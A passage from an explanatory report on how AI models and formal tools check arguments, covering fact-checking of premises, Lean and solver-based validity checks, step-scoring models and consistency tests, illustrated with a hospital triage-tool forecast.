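| Statistic | Missed emergencies fell from 8% to 5%. | Find the original report and recalculate the percentages from the raw counts. | Do they measure what the argument needs? |
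| Causal claim | The tool caused the fall. | Find the studies and see whether they had a comparison group. | Could something else explain the result? |
| Prediction | The tool will prevent 300 missed emergencies next year. | Collect results from other hospitals now, and score the forecast in a year. | Are those hospitals similar enough? |
| Definition | A "missed emergency" is an urgent patient who waited over an hour. | See whether every source uses the term in this way. | Is this the right definition for the decision? |
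| Value | One missed emergency is worse than ten false alarms. | Check related facts, such as how long staff spend on a false alarm. | Is it right? |

One sentence can contain several types of claim. "In a trial, the tool cut missed emergencies from 8% to 5%" gives a statistic, but the word "cut" also implies that the tool caused the fall. Suppose the trial compared the year before the hospital installed the tool with the year after, and the hospital also hired 20 nurses in between. A pipeline that finds both percentages in the trial report may label the whole sentence "supported", even though the extra nurses could account for the entire fall. A careful checker would label the statistic "supported" but not the causal claim.

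Different definitions can look like a disagreement about facts. If one trial counts patients who waited over an hour and another counts only those who waited over four, their percentages will differ even if the tool worked equally well in both. Software can find the two definitions and flag the mismatch, but the hospital still has to decide which delay it cares about.

### Where judgement enters

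Suppose two studies use the same definition and still disagree. The manufacturer's trial found a fall from 8% to 5%, and a later university study found a fall from 8% to 7%. A program can follow a rule such as "trust the larger study", "trust the newer study" or "trust the study with no commercial sponsor". But if the manufacturer's trial was larger, the rules give different answers, and someone has to decide which rule matters most. AVeriTeC's label for conflicting evidence lets a system report the disagreement without resolving it. This is often the most useful thing the system can do, because the reader can then try the argument with both figures. By the report's method, the tool would prevent 300 missed emergencies a year using the manufacturer's figure and 100 using the university's.

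A checker may fail to recognise that a source should not count as evidence at all. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model checking a claim about a gun ban. The model took evidence from an inauthentic source, treated a ban on assault weapons as a ban on all guns, and concluded that the claim was true. Professional fact-checkers had used the same source only to show where the claim was spreading.

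Old and partial studies raise a similar problem. The trial might have tested a 2022 version of the software on adults under 65, while the hospital would be buying the 2026 version for patients of all ages. A model can find the version number and the age range, but whether the trial still counts depends on what changed between versions. New screen colours would hardly matter, but a rebuilt sorting method might make the old result nearly worthless. A premise that passes all these checks may still not support the conclusion.

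Premises about what matters require a decision even with better sources. A survey could establish that 70% of patients would accept ten false alarms to prevent one missed emergency, but the hospital would still have to decide how much the patients' preference should count against the nurses' workload.

### Letting a person correct the model

Professional fact-checkers often use verdicts between true and false, such as "mostly true", "mixture" or "missing context". Choosing between them takes some of the same judgement about how much each piece of evidence counts. Sahnan and colleagues built Co-FactChecker so that a person could supply it. The system works like this:

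1. A model retrieves evidence and drafts a verdict, a short explanation and a reasoning trace, which is a written record of the steps it took.
2. A person reads the trace and comments on the steps in ordinary language.
3. A second model turns each comment into an edit, which deletes a step, corrects a step or adds guidance for what follows.
4. The first model continues from the edited trace and produces a new verdict.

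In an ordinary chat, a mistaken step stays in the conversation and may keep influencing the answer, but editing the trace can remove it. Sahnan and colleagues also give a proof that editing can do better than chat, though it assumes that a mistake left in the conversation keeps doing harm.

On 987 claims from four fact-checking sites, corrections raised the verdicts' F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, from 0.17 to 0.28. On 172 claims from the site Snopes, selected because they were neither fully true nor fully false, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.32. The scores are low partly because some of the verdicts are close to each other.

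These tests, however, used GPT-4o-mini in place of a human expert and gave it the published fact-check, including the correct verdict. The gains therefore show how much a model improves with feedback based on the correct answer. Exploring many lines of reasoning without expert feedback raised the scores to 0.22 and 0.27, so extra computing alone achieved nearly half of each gain. Giving the same kind of feedback through ordinary chat produced scores of 0.24 and 0.28. The difference between chat and editing was within the margin of error on both datasets.

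Sahnan and colleagues also ran a small study with two professional fact-checkers and three researchers, who worked on claims drawn from a set of 14. Overall, the participants preferred editing to chat. They rated human–AI collaboration 3.3 out of 5 for its potential to speed up fact-checking, where 3 meant "It has potential". They compared the quality of the verdicts, but the study did not measure how often their corrections made a verdict right. Sahnan and colleagues also told them to treat the supplied evidence as sufficient, so the study could not show how much a person adds by finding a better source.

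Participants' remarks are more informative about what a person can contribute. Participants noticed that the model often treated thin evidence as complete and speculated to fill the gaps. It also confused what someone had said with a journalist's interpretation of it, a mistake they thought any human would spot at once. But a separate model made the edits in response to people's comments, and one participant found that it had misunderstood a comment and changed the wrong thing, after which the reasoning was hard to fix.

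### Will models judge sources better than readers?

There is a good case that they soon will. Most readers of the triage report would never open the trial, let alone look for later studies, check who paid for them and compare software versions. A model can do all of that in minutes. Models are also improving quickly. On the 172 Snopes claims, the newer model GLM 5.2 scored 0.31 without corrections, about the same as the older model scored with them.

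Desai and colleagues found a much larger improvement on a different task that requires a reader's judgement. Models had to decide whether a person or an AI system wrote a text, and whether a person or an AI system came up with its ideas. In 2024, GPT-4o got both answers right 27% of the time on a sample of 860 documents, while the leading models of late 2026 did so 91% of the time. A claim based on the 2024 result that models lacked the necessary judgement would have been wrong within about two years.

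But Desai and colleagues could measure that improvement only because they had documents whose origin was known. A claim that models judge sources well needs the same kind of support. Researchers could collect studies that later, larger studies either confirmed or overturned, give models and human readers only what was available at the time, and compare how often each trusted the right ones. The later studies would have to be published after the models were trained, since a model might otherwise have learned how each case turned out. The test would also need enough cases where the better-known source was wrong, or a model could do well just by trusting famous journals.

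If a model beat careful readers on such a test, a hospital would have good reason to rely on its judgement about which of two conflicting trials to believe. The test could not cover the premise that one missed emergency is worse than ten false alarms, because no later study will confirm or overturn it.

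## Checking whether the conclusion follows

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion may not follow from them. If someone has written the argument in a formal language, a program can often check whether the conclusion follows without error. But most arguments are in ordinary language, and translating them into a formal language introduces mistakes that the program can't detect.

### What a program can decide by rule

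Proof assistants such as Lean give the most reliable checks. An author writes a theorem and its proof as computer code, and a small core program called the kernel tests every step. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. This works even for very long proofs. The timeline kept by Lean FRO, which develops Lean, includes Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose original proof filled more than 100 pages.

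A reader of a Lean proof needs to look for the word "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step, because Lean processes a file that contains it and only gives a warning. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, therefore mentions that the files of LeanMarathon, a system that formalised seven theorems from two research papers, contain no "sorry".

Lean's kernel checks a supplied proof. Whether a program can determine that an argument is valid without being given a proof depends on the logic the argument is written in.

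Propositional logic treats whole statements as units and joins them with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". A program can try every combination of true and false, and the argument is valid if no combination makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This check always produces an answer, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra statement, so sixty statements have more than a billion billion. Modern solvers use shortcuts that usually avoid most of this work, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every argument.

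First-order logic adds "every" and "some", along with properties and relations, so it can express a rule such as "every patient over 65 sees a second nurse". A program can confirm any valid argument in this logic, because each one has a finite proof and the program can go through all possible proofs until it finds one that works. If the argument is invalid, no proof exists, and the search may never end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no program can correctly classify every first-order argument as valid or invalid.

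Programs can still recognise many invalid arguments by finding a counterexample, an imaginary case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. But they run with a time limit and may return "unknown", in which case the user can't tell whether the argument is invalid or the program needed more time.

### Checking ordinary reasoning with a solver

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a system that applies such a solver to a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes in ordinary language on the way to an answer. VeriCoT handles each step of the reasoning in turn:

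1. *Translate the step.* A language model rewrites the step as a formula in first-order logic. It reuses the vocabulary of earlier steps and adds new terms where it needs them. If several attempts fail, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable".
2. *Compare it with what came before.* A solver called Z3 tests whether the formula follows from the earlier ones, contradicts them or does neither.
3. *Supply missing premises.* If the formula does neither, the language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the earlier formulas, and Z3 tests whether the rest are enough. If they are not, VeriCoT marks the step "ungrounded".
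4. *Judge the premises.* A model acting as judge decides whether the source really contains each premise attributed to it, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable.

In VeriCoT's example, the question is whether a boy called Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The source document gives the benefit to children under 21 who live with a parent. The model's first step, that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, comes directly from the question. The second step, that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, follows from his year of birth only once VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The third step, that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, follows from the document's rule because 18 is under 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then needs no further premises.

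Feng, Weir and colleagues write that if the second step had been "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction. But their own formulas allow that step, because a Charlie aged 14 would satisfy both limits. The step would only lack support. People easily confuse a lack of support with a contradiction, whereas a solver tests for them separately.

The researchers tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter (small artificial sets of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (questions about tax law). The column for reasoning that failed the check can be calculated from their other figures.

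| Dataset | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers when it failed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

On ProofWriter, passing the check is strong evidence that the answer is right. On the biomedical questions it is hardly any evidence, since answers that failed were correct almost as often as answers that passed. On the tax questions, only about one in six correct answers passed. A hospital that rejected every report failing such a check would therefore mostly reject reports with correct conclusions. The most common fault was an ungrounded step.

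These figures also measure the final answers, and a model can reach a correct answer through a bad inference. They don't show how often VeriCoT was right about an individual step.

Revising the reasoning to pass the checker had little effect on the accuracy of the answers. When the model used VeriCoT's error reports to revise its reasoning on ProofWriter, the share of reasoning that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of correct answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, more reasoning passed and accuracy rose by less than two points.

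The model that judged the added premises rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones acceptable, depending on the dataset, but only 77% to 81% of them necessary. VeriCoT ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A current model could probably translate more steps and find better premises.

### A triage inference in logic

The step from claims 1 and 2 of the triage argument to claim 3 is short enough to translate by hand. In a form that a solver could use, the three claims are:

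- *Trial result:* trial rate without tool = 0.08, and trial rate with tool = 0.05
- *Patients:* patients per year = 10,000
- *Forecast:* missed emergencies prevented per year = 300

A solver would report that the forecast neither follows from the other two lines nor contradicts them, because nothing connects the number prevented to the other quantities. Two more premises make the connection:

- *Transfer:* the rates at this hospital, without and with the tool, equal the rates in the trial
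- *Counting:* missed emergencies prevented = patients × (rate here without tool − rate here with tool)

Now 10,000 × (0.08 − 0.05) = 300, and the solver accepts the inference. To get there, the translator had to make several assumptions that are not in the text:

- The hospital currently misses emergencies as often as the trial's hospital did. If it misses only 2%, there are just 200 missed emergencies a year, and no tool could prevent 300.
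- The whole difference between the two rates is due to the tool. The trial-result line drops this causal claim, and the counting premise brings it back without stating it.
- The hospital will see as many patients next year as it does now.
- The percentages are shares of all patients.

If the percentages are instead shares of real emergencies, say 1,000 a year, the translator would put 1,000 in the counting premise. The solver would then derive 30 and report that the forecast of 300 contradicts the premises. In both cases, the solver's result would be correct for the formulas it was given.

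A solver or proof assistant establishes that one formal statement follows from others, but not that those statements mean what the author meant. Feng, Weir and colleagues list this translation gap among the limitations of VeriCoT, which cannot guarantee that the original reasoning is correct even when its translation passes the check.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematics gives some idea of how wide the gap can be, because experts can separate a mistake in a proof from a misreading of the problem. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues more than 1,100 of them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports the results of running Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems the site listed as open in December 2025.

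Aletheia includes a verifier, a model that reads proposed solutions in ordinary mathematical language and filters out those it judges wrong. It let through 212 of the 700. Mathematicians then graded these and set 12 aside as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. They sorted the other 200 as follows:

| Grade | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
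| Technically correct, but not an answer to the question Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

A proof assistant could have rejected the 137 flawed solutions, since nobody can complete a formal proof from a broken argument. It would have accepted the 50 solutions in the middle row if someone had formalised the problems as Aletheia read them. Those 50 answered the wrong question and make up 79% of the 63 technically correct solutions, so even a perfect check of the proofs would have left the mathematicians with mostly irrelevant results.

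Most of the misreadings occurred because some technical terms have more than one accepted meaning and nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site. Supplying those definitions would probably have prevented many of these errors.

Other cases were harder to detect. Bloom's site had accurately copied problem 75, about infinite graphs, from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated it there. Aletheia solved the misstated problem, which was non-trivial, and the researchers learned only by consulting outside experts that Erdős had intended a different one. Comparing the solution with the printed problem could not have revealed this, because the mistake was in the printed version.

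The 79% figure probably overstates how often translations go wrong in general. A careless statement often makes a problem much easier than its author intended, so a system that tries 700 hard problems will tend to solve the misstated ones. Only 13 solutions survived, and eight of those were already in the published literature. Searching the literature and confirming the intended meaning took the team longer than any other part of the work.

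Other projects have had the same difficulty. Reviewers for *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, rejected one version of Vaught's conjecture, which rules out certain sizes of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, a well-known assumption in set theory, says that no such sizes exist, so anyone who assumes it can prove this version in one line. Lean would accept that proof, but mathematicians would learn nothing from it about what they wanted to know. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI system's Lean proof of a vaguely worded problem. Erdős's intention was unclear, so someone had to choose an interpretation first.

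People can do some of this work once, before any system attempts a problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, chosen in advance, and requires formal verification of every solution. If the formal statement of a problem is correct, Lean can check any number of attempts at it without further human help. This approach suits hospital reports less well, because each report makes new claims that someone would have to translate.

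### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a formal proof may have problems. The company promises to correct errors and add more Lean proofs.

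OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

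The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. This is unsurprising, since Lean would catch a sign error that broke a proof, but a single error is little evidence about the rest. OpenAI found these problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, and outside experts have had little time to look for others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

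A Lean proof also does not establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Infobae reports that only seven struck him as noteworthy and only one had a formal verification.

Without a Lean proof, somebody has to follow the argument, which is not always possible. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about the release, and its reply described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". That verdict could be right, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model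 rejects correct proofs.

### Models that score single steps

Researchers have trained models, usually called process reward models, to do this kind of reading one step at a time. They take a problem and a partial solution and estimate whether the latest step is correct. One way to train them is to pay people to label steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 such labels on solutions to mathematics problems.

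A method that takes fewer resources has a language model continue the solution from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the known answer. This requires an answer key, so it works for mathematics problems but not for the triage forecast. The count is also an imperfect measure of whether the step is valid, because a model can recover from an invalid step or go wrong after a valid one.

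*ProcessBench* (2024), by Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how well such models find errors. Experts marked the first mistake, if any, in 3,400 worked solutions, mostly to competition mathematics problems. A model had to identify that step or report that there was no mistake. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, the best of the trained step-scoring models averaged about 57. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that was only prompted to look for errors, averaged about 88. Models have become far better at mathematics since 2024, so error rates on this test are probably much lower now.

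Results are less favourable on harder material. In First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, 11 mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which describes the company's own attempts, also notes that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without experts.

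Aletheia's verifier, which judged whole solutions, also passed more flawed solutions than sound ones. Even a fairly good checker can do this when most of the arguments it receives are bad. For example, if 70 of the 700 solutions were technically correct, and the verifier passed 90% of those and 22% of the other 630, it would have passed 63 correct solutions and about 137 flawed ones, which are the numbers the mathematicians found. The real rates are unknown because Feng, Trinh and colleagues graded only the solutions that passed.

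Long arguments are also more likely to trigger false alarms. If a model wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 64% of flawless 50-step arguments. Someone has to decide how low a step's score must be before it counts as wrong. Raising that threshold catches more errors but also makes readers spend more time rechecking sound steps.

Some projects use both exact and statistical checks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a system that worked on twelve open problems. Its source projects report Lean proofs for results on five of them, while a model reviewed the results on the other seven. Readers have much better reason to trust the proofs that Lean checked.

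### Analogy and generalisation

A step-scoring model can learn from mathematical steps labelled right or wrong. Inductive steps are harder to label this way. The triage forecast, for example, generalises from the trial's patients to patients at large and relies on an analogy between the trial's hospital and this one.

A program can check part of a generalisation exactly. Suppose the trial had 1,000 patients with the tool and 1,000 without. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, gives a fall in missed emergencies of about 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points. For 10,000 patients, that is about 80 to 520 fewer missed emergencies a year, so the report's figure of 300 is much less certain than it looks.

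The formula assumes that the trial's patients are like a random sample of the patients this hospital will treat. Few trials choose their patients that way. If this one took only adults who agreed to take part, the calculation ignores any difference between them and the children or unconscious patients who arrive by ambulance. A larger trial would narrow the range but would not make the sample more typical of the hospital's patients.

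Analogy gives a program even less to work with, because good and bad analogies can have exactly the same form. For example:

- The tool worked at the trial's hospital. That hospital has a nurse who examines each arrival, and so does ours. So the tool will work here.
- The tool worked at the trial's hospital. That hospital has a blue front door, and so does ours. So the tool will work here.

A solver would reject both as invalid. To identify the better one, a checker has to know how the tool works. If it relies on measurements that a nurse takes, having a nurse matters and the colour of the door does not. A language model could easily handle this pair. It could also list dozens of less obvious similarities and differences, such as the age of the patients or the make of the monitoring equipment, and suggest which are important.

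Measuring how often those suggestions are right would require records of the same tool in several hospitals. Researchers could show a model the results from one hospital, have it predict which others would see the same benefit, and compare its predictions with what happened. No such records exist for a tool that has been through only one trial, so a hospital considering it has to judge for itself whether it is similar enough to the one in the trial.

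## Testing an argument for consistency

Checking a premise takes evidence, and checking a forecast like the one in claim 3 may take records that nobody has. A checker can look for inconsistency without either, by finding out whether a set of claims could all be true together. There are three common places to look:

- *Within one text.* The checker looks for claims in a report that contradict each other.
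- *Within one model.* The checker asks the same model related questions, such as a claim, a paraphrase of it and its negation, and compares the answers.
- *Between models.* The checker puts the same question to several models and sees whether they agree.

### Contradictions within one text

The simplest contradictions involve two claims, as when a report puts the hospital at 10,000 patients on one page and 7,000 on another. A language model can compare every pair of claims, which means 435 comparisons for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100. But some contradictions need three claims or more. Suppose the triage report contained these:

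- The hospital sees 10,000 patients a year.
- Emergencies make up 5% of its patients.
- It sees 800 emergencies a year.

Any two of these claims could be true together, but all three could not, because 5% of 10,000 is 500. Comparing claims in pairs would miss the contradiction. Testing every group of claims is impractical, since 30 claims form more than a billion groups.

He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, describe a system called QXR that looks for such conflicts and removes them:

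1. *Test the whole set.* A language model reads all the claims and answers "consistent" or "inconsistent".
2. *Narrow down the conflict.* If the set is inconsistent, QXR splits it and tests the parts, until it has a group of claims that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one of them went. A conflict may need claims from both halves, so QXR keeps one half in the background while it searches the other.
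3. *Delete a claim.* QXR removes at least one claim from each conflict it has found.
4. *Repeat.* It stops when the model judges the remaining claims consistent.

The number of tests grows slowly with the number of claims, so finding a three-claim conflict among 100 claims should take tens of tests. But QXR depends on the language model's answers, so if the model misses a conflict in the first step, QXR never searches for it.

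He and colleagues tried QXR on sets of about 30 claims. They built most of these sets from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER, and planted contradictions in them. They also used a third dataset, RAMDocs, which contains conflicting search results. For comparison, they asked the same models directly for the largest consistent set of claims.

| Model and dataset | Valid claims kept, asked directly | Valid claims kept, QXR | F1, asked directly | F1, QXR |
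|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, VitaminC | 61.7% | 95.7% | 0.762 | 0.966 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VitaminC | 57.4% | 96.8% | 0.611 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, FEVER | 98.4% | 95.8% | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, RAMDocs | 81.4% | 85.4% | 0.882 | 0.870 |

Models asked directly often deleted far more than they needed to, and QXR largely prevented this on VitaminC. On FEVER and RAMDocs, it raised F1 for every model tested except one on each dataset, as the table shows. VitaminC is a limited test of the system's main purpose, because every contradiction planted there was between two claims.

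The scores also do not measure whether QXR keeps the true claims. In these tests, QXR found one conflict per round. Deleting any claim in that conflict would have resolved it, so QXR used a fixed tie-breaking rule to choose which one to delete. He and colleagues counted any repair of the smallest possible size as correct, so a system could delete the true claim from a contradictory pair and still get a perfect score.

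In the hospital example, deleting any one of the three claims restores consistency. If the figure of 800 comes from the hospital's own log and the 5% is a national average, a person would probably delete the 5% claim. He et al. suggest that QXR could do something similar if each claim had a deletion penalty, with higher penalties for more reliable claims. Someone would then have to decide how reliable each claim is. They also warn that a contradiction may reflect a real disagreement between sources, in which case automatic deletion could remove a correct minority view.

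### Asking one model related questions

A report may contain no contradictions even though the model that wrote it would have given a different answer to a slightly different question. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sorts tests for this into three kinds. For the claim "the tool will prevent at least 300 missed emergencies next year", they would work like this:

- *Paraphrase:* a reworded version of the claim should get the same probability.
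- *Implied claim:* "at least 100" should get a probability at least as high as "at least 300", since preventing 300 means preventing 100.
- *Negation:* the probabilities of "at least 300" and "fewer than 300" should add up to 1.

The inconsistency in a model's probabilities can be measured by how much someone betting on them would be certain to lose. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. If each probability is the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 when the statement is true, a bettor using these prices would pay 1.10 for both tickets. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the tickets return 1 in total and the bettor loses 0.10 whatever happens. If the probabilities added up to 0.90, the bettor would lose the same amount by selling both tickets.

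A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability, if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Once someone has established how the statements given those probabilities are logically related, coherence can be checked exactly, even if nobody knows which statements are true.

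Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed tests of this kind for models that may be better at a task than the people examining them. They began with chess, testing Leela, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring certain positions should not affect who is winning, but in rare cases it changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%.

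Language models can fail simple consistency tests. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and of its negation, which should add up to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases, and in 52.6% for the older GPT-3.5. They also had GPT-3.5 decide whether to grant suspects bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail at first but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

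*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to ten checks and measured failures on a common scale, the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting the inconsistency. Small differences between runs are unavoidable, so the paper counted an inconsistency as a failure only if it was at least as bad as giving a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction websites and 27% of the checks on implied claims.

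More recent models vary widely in coherence. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models about future stock returns, with each question in a separate session. Its measure of incoherence is equivalent to finding the nearest coherent set of probabilities and taking the largest change to any one probability. For the 0.6 and 0.5 in the example, this is 5 percentage points, since both would have to fall by that much. The average was about 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make incoherence ten times worse.

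*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two consistency measures. It compared the probabilities a model gave to different outcomes of the same event, such as mutually exclusive ones. Models may stay coherent more easily in such comparisons than across separate sessions, as when a hospital's managers each put their own question to a model.

### Comparing several models

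If one model's answers agree with each other, the model may simply be making the same mistake every time. Asking other models can reveal some of those mistakes. Kumar (2026), in *EdgeJury*, describes a system in which four small language models answer a question and criticise each other's answers. Another model call combines the results into a final answer. A last call then lists the factual claims in it and compares each one with the four original answers:

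- If any answer contradicts the claim, the label is "contradicted".
- If at least three answers support it and none contradicts it, the label is "consistent".
- Otherwise, the label is "uncertain".

Kumar checked a subset by hand and found that 94.2% of the claims labelled "consistent" were correct. The whole system answered 76.2% of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 62.8% for a single model.

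The label is weaker evidence than "three models agree" suggests. Two of the four answers came from the same model with different instructions, and a third came from a smaller model in the same family, so agreement among those three alone could get a claim labelled "consistent". The final answer was also built from the same answers used to test it, so some agreement was likely. As Kumar acknowledges, the system cannot detect an error that all the models make. This is a serious limitation because models often share errors.

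Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If one model estimates that the tool would prevent 300 missed emergencies a year and another estimates 30, at least one of them is wrong, or they interpreted the question differently. A reader who investigates may find that the two models applied the trial's percentages to different totals.

### Working out which arguments survive

A good report may contain conflicting claims on purpose, because it sets out objections and replies to them. Deleting claims until everything agrees would remove that discussion. The reader needs to know which arguments still hold after all the objections are considered.

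A program can work this out by a fixed rule if someone supplies a list of the arguments and of which ones attack which:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument whose attackers have all fallen.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and mark whatever is left as undecided.

Take three arguments about the triage tool:

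- *A:* The trial's records list patients aged 18 to 90, so it did not take place in a children's hospital.
- *B:* The trial took place in a children's hospital, so its results do not apply here.
- *C:* The tool reduced missed emergencies in the trial, so it will do so here.

Argument A attacks argument B, and B attacks argument C. The program accepts A because nothing attacks it, rejects B because A attacks it, and accepts C because its only attacker, B, has been rejected. A depends on the patients' ages. If nobody had looked them up, A would be missing from the list, and the program would accept B and reject C under the same rule. The program applies the rule correctly, but it cannot supply an objection that nobody has entered.

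This rule leaves some disputes unresolved. Suppose one argument relies on the manufacturer's trial, another relies on the university's less favourable study, and each attacks the other. Since each has an attacker, the program marks both as undecided.

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets people use this method without learning a formal language. Its main example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit over the ownership of a baseball. The tool's file on the case contains 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules. A symbolic engine, a conventional program that follows fixed rules, uses these to construct 77 arguments and 24 attacks, and labels each conclusion as accepted, rejected or undecided. A user can switch an assumption on or off and see which labels change. For example, switching on an assumption about fairness adds the conclusion that the two men should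 share the proceeds from the ball equally, which the engine labels undecided.

The language model mainly translates. When a user types a new rule in plain English, the model proposes a formal version. A program checks that the proposal is well formed, a second model call comments on whether it matches the request, and the user sees the proposal in both English and formal notation before deciding whether to apply it. The model also answers questions about the case from a set of documents, but it does not determine which arguments are accepted.

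This arrangement keeps the language model's errors out of the calculation, but the model can still mistranslate the request. Bowers and colleagues note that two runs may translate the same request differently. If a user approves a bad translation, the calculation will be correct but based on the wrong rule, a problem that also affects proof assistants. The paper demonstrates the tool but does not measure how often users notice such mistakes.

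ABDA-NL also lets the user rank assumptions and rules by strength, so that an argument cannot defeat a stronger one it contradicts. A manager who trusts the university's study more than the manufacturer's trial could rank the study higher to break the deadlock between them. The manager would have to judge the ranking, and the engine would then calculate its consequences exactly.

Other systems leave that judgement to a model. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write arguments for and against a claim, then a judge model compares them in pairs and picks the more persuasive one. A formula turns the results into a probability, and the system labels the claim true if this is above 0.5. In one medical example, the two sides began with equal strength, and the judge's comparison raised the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. The formula always gives the same output for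 the same comparisons, but the accuracy of the verdict depends on which arguments the judge picks as more persuasive.

### Consistency and truth

If the checker has read the claims correctly, a contradiction proves that at least one of them is false. But claims can be consistent with each other and still all be false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody could make a Dutch book against those forecasts (a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss), but they would be terrible forecasts. Similarly, an AI system could invent the trial, the patient numbers and the false-alarm rate in the triage report and still make all the figures agree.

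More consistent models tend to be more accurate. When Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by coherence and by accuracy, the rankings had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical order. Paleka and colleagues also found a correlation overall, though it varied widely between checks. On questions taken from news articles, models that did better on the negation check were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Some of the overall correlation probably arises because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

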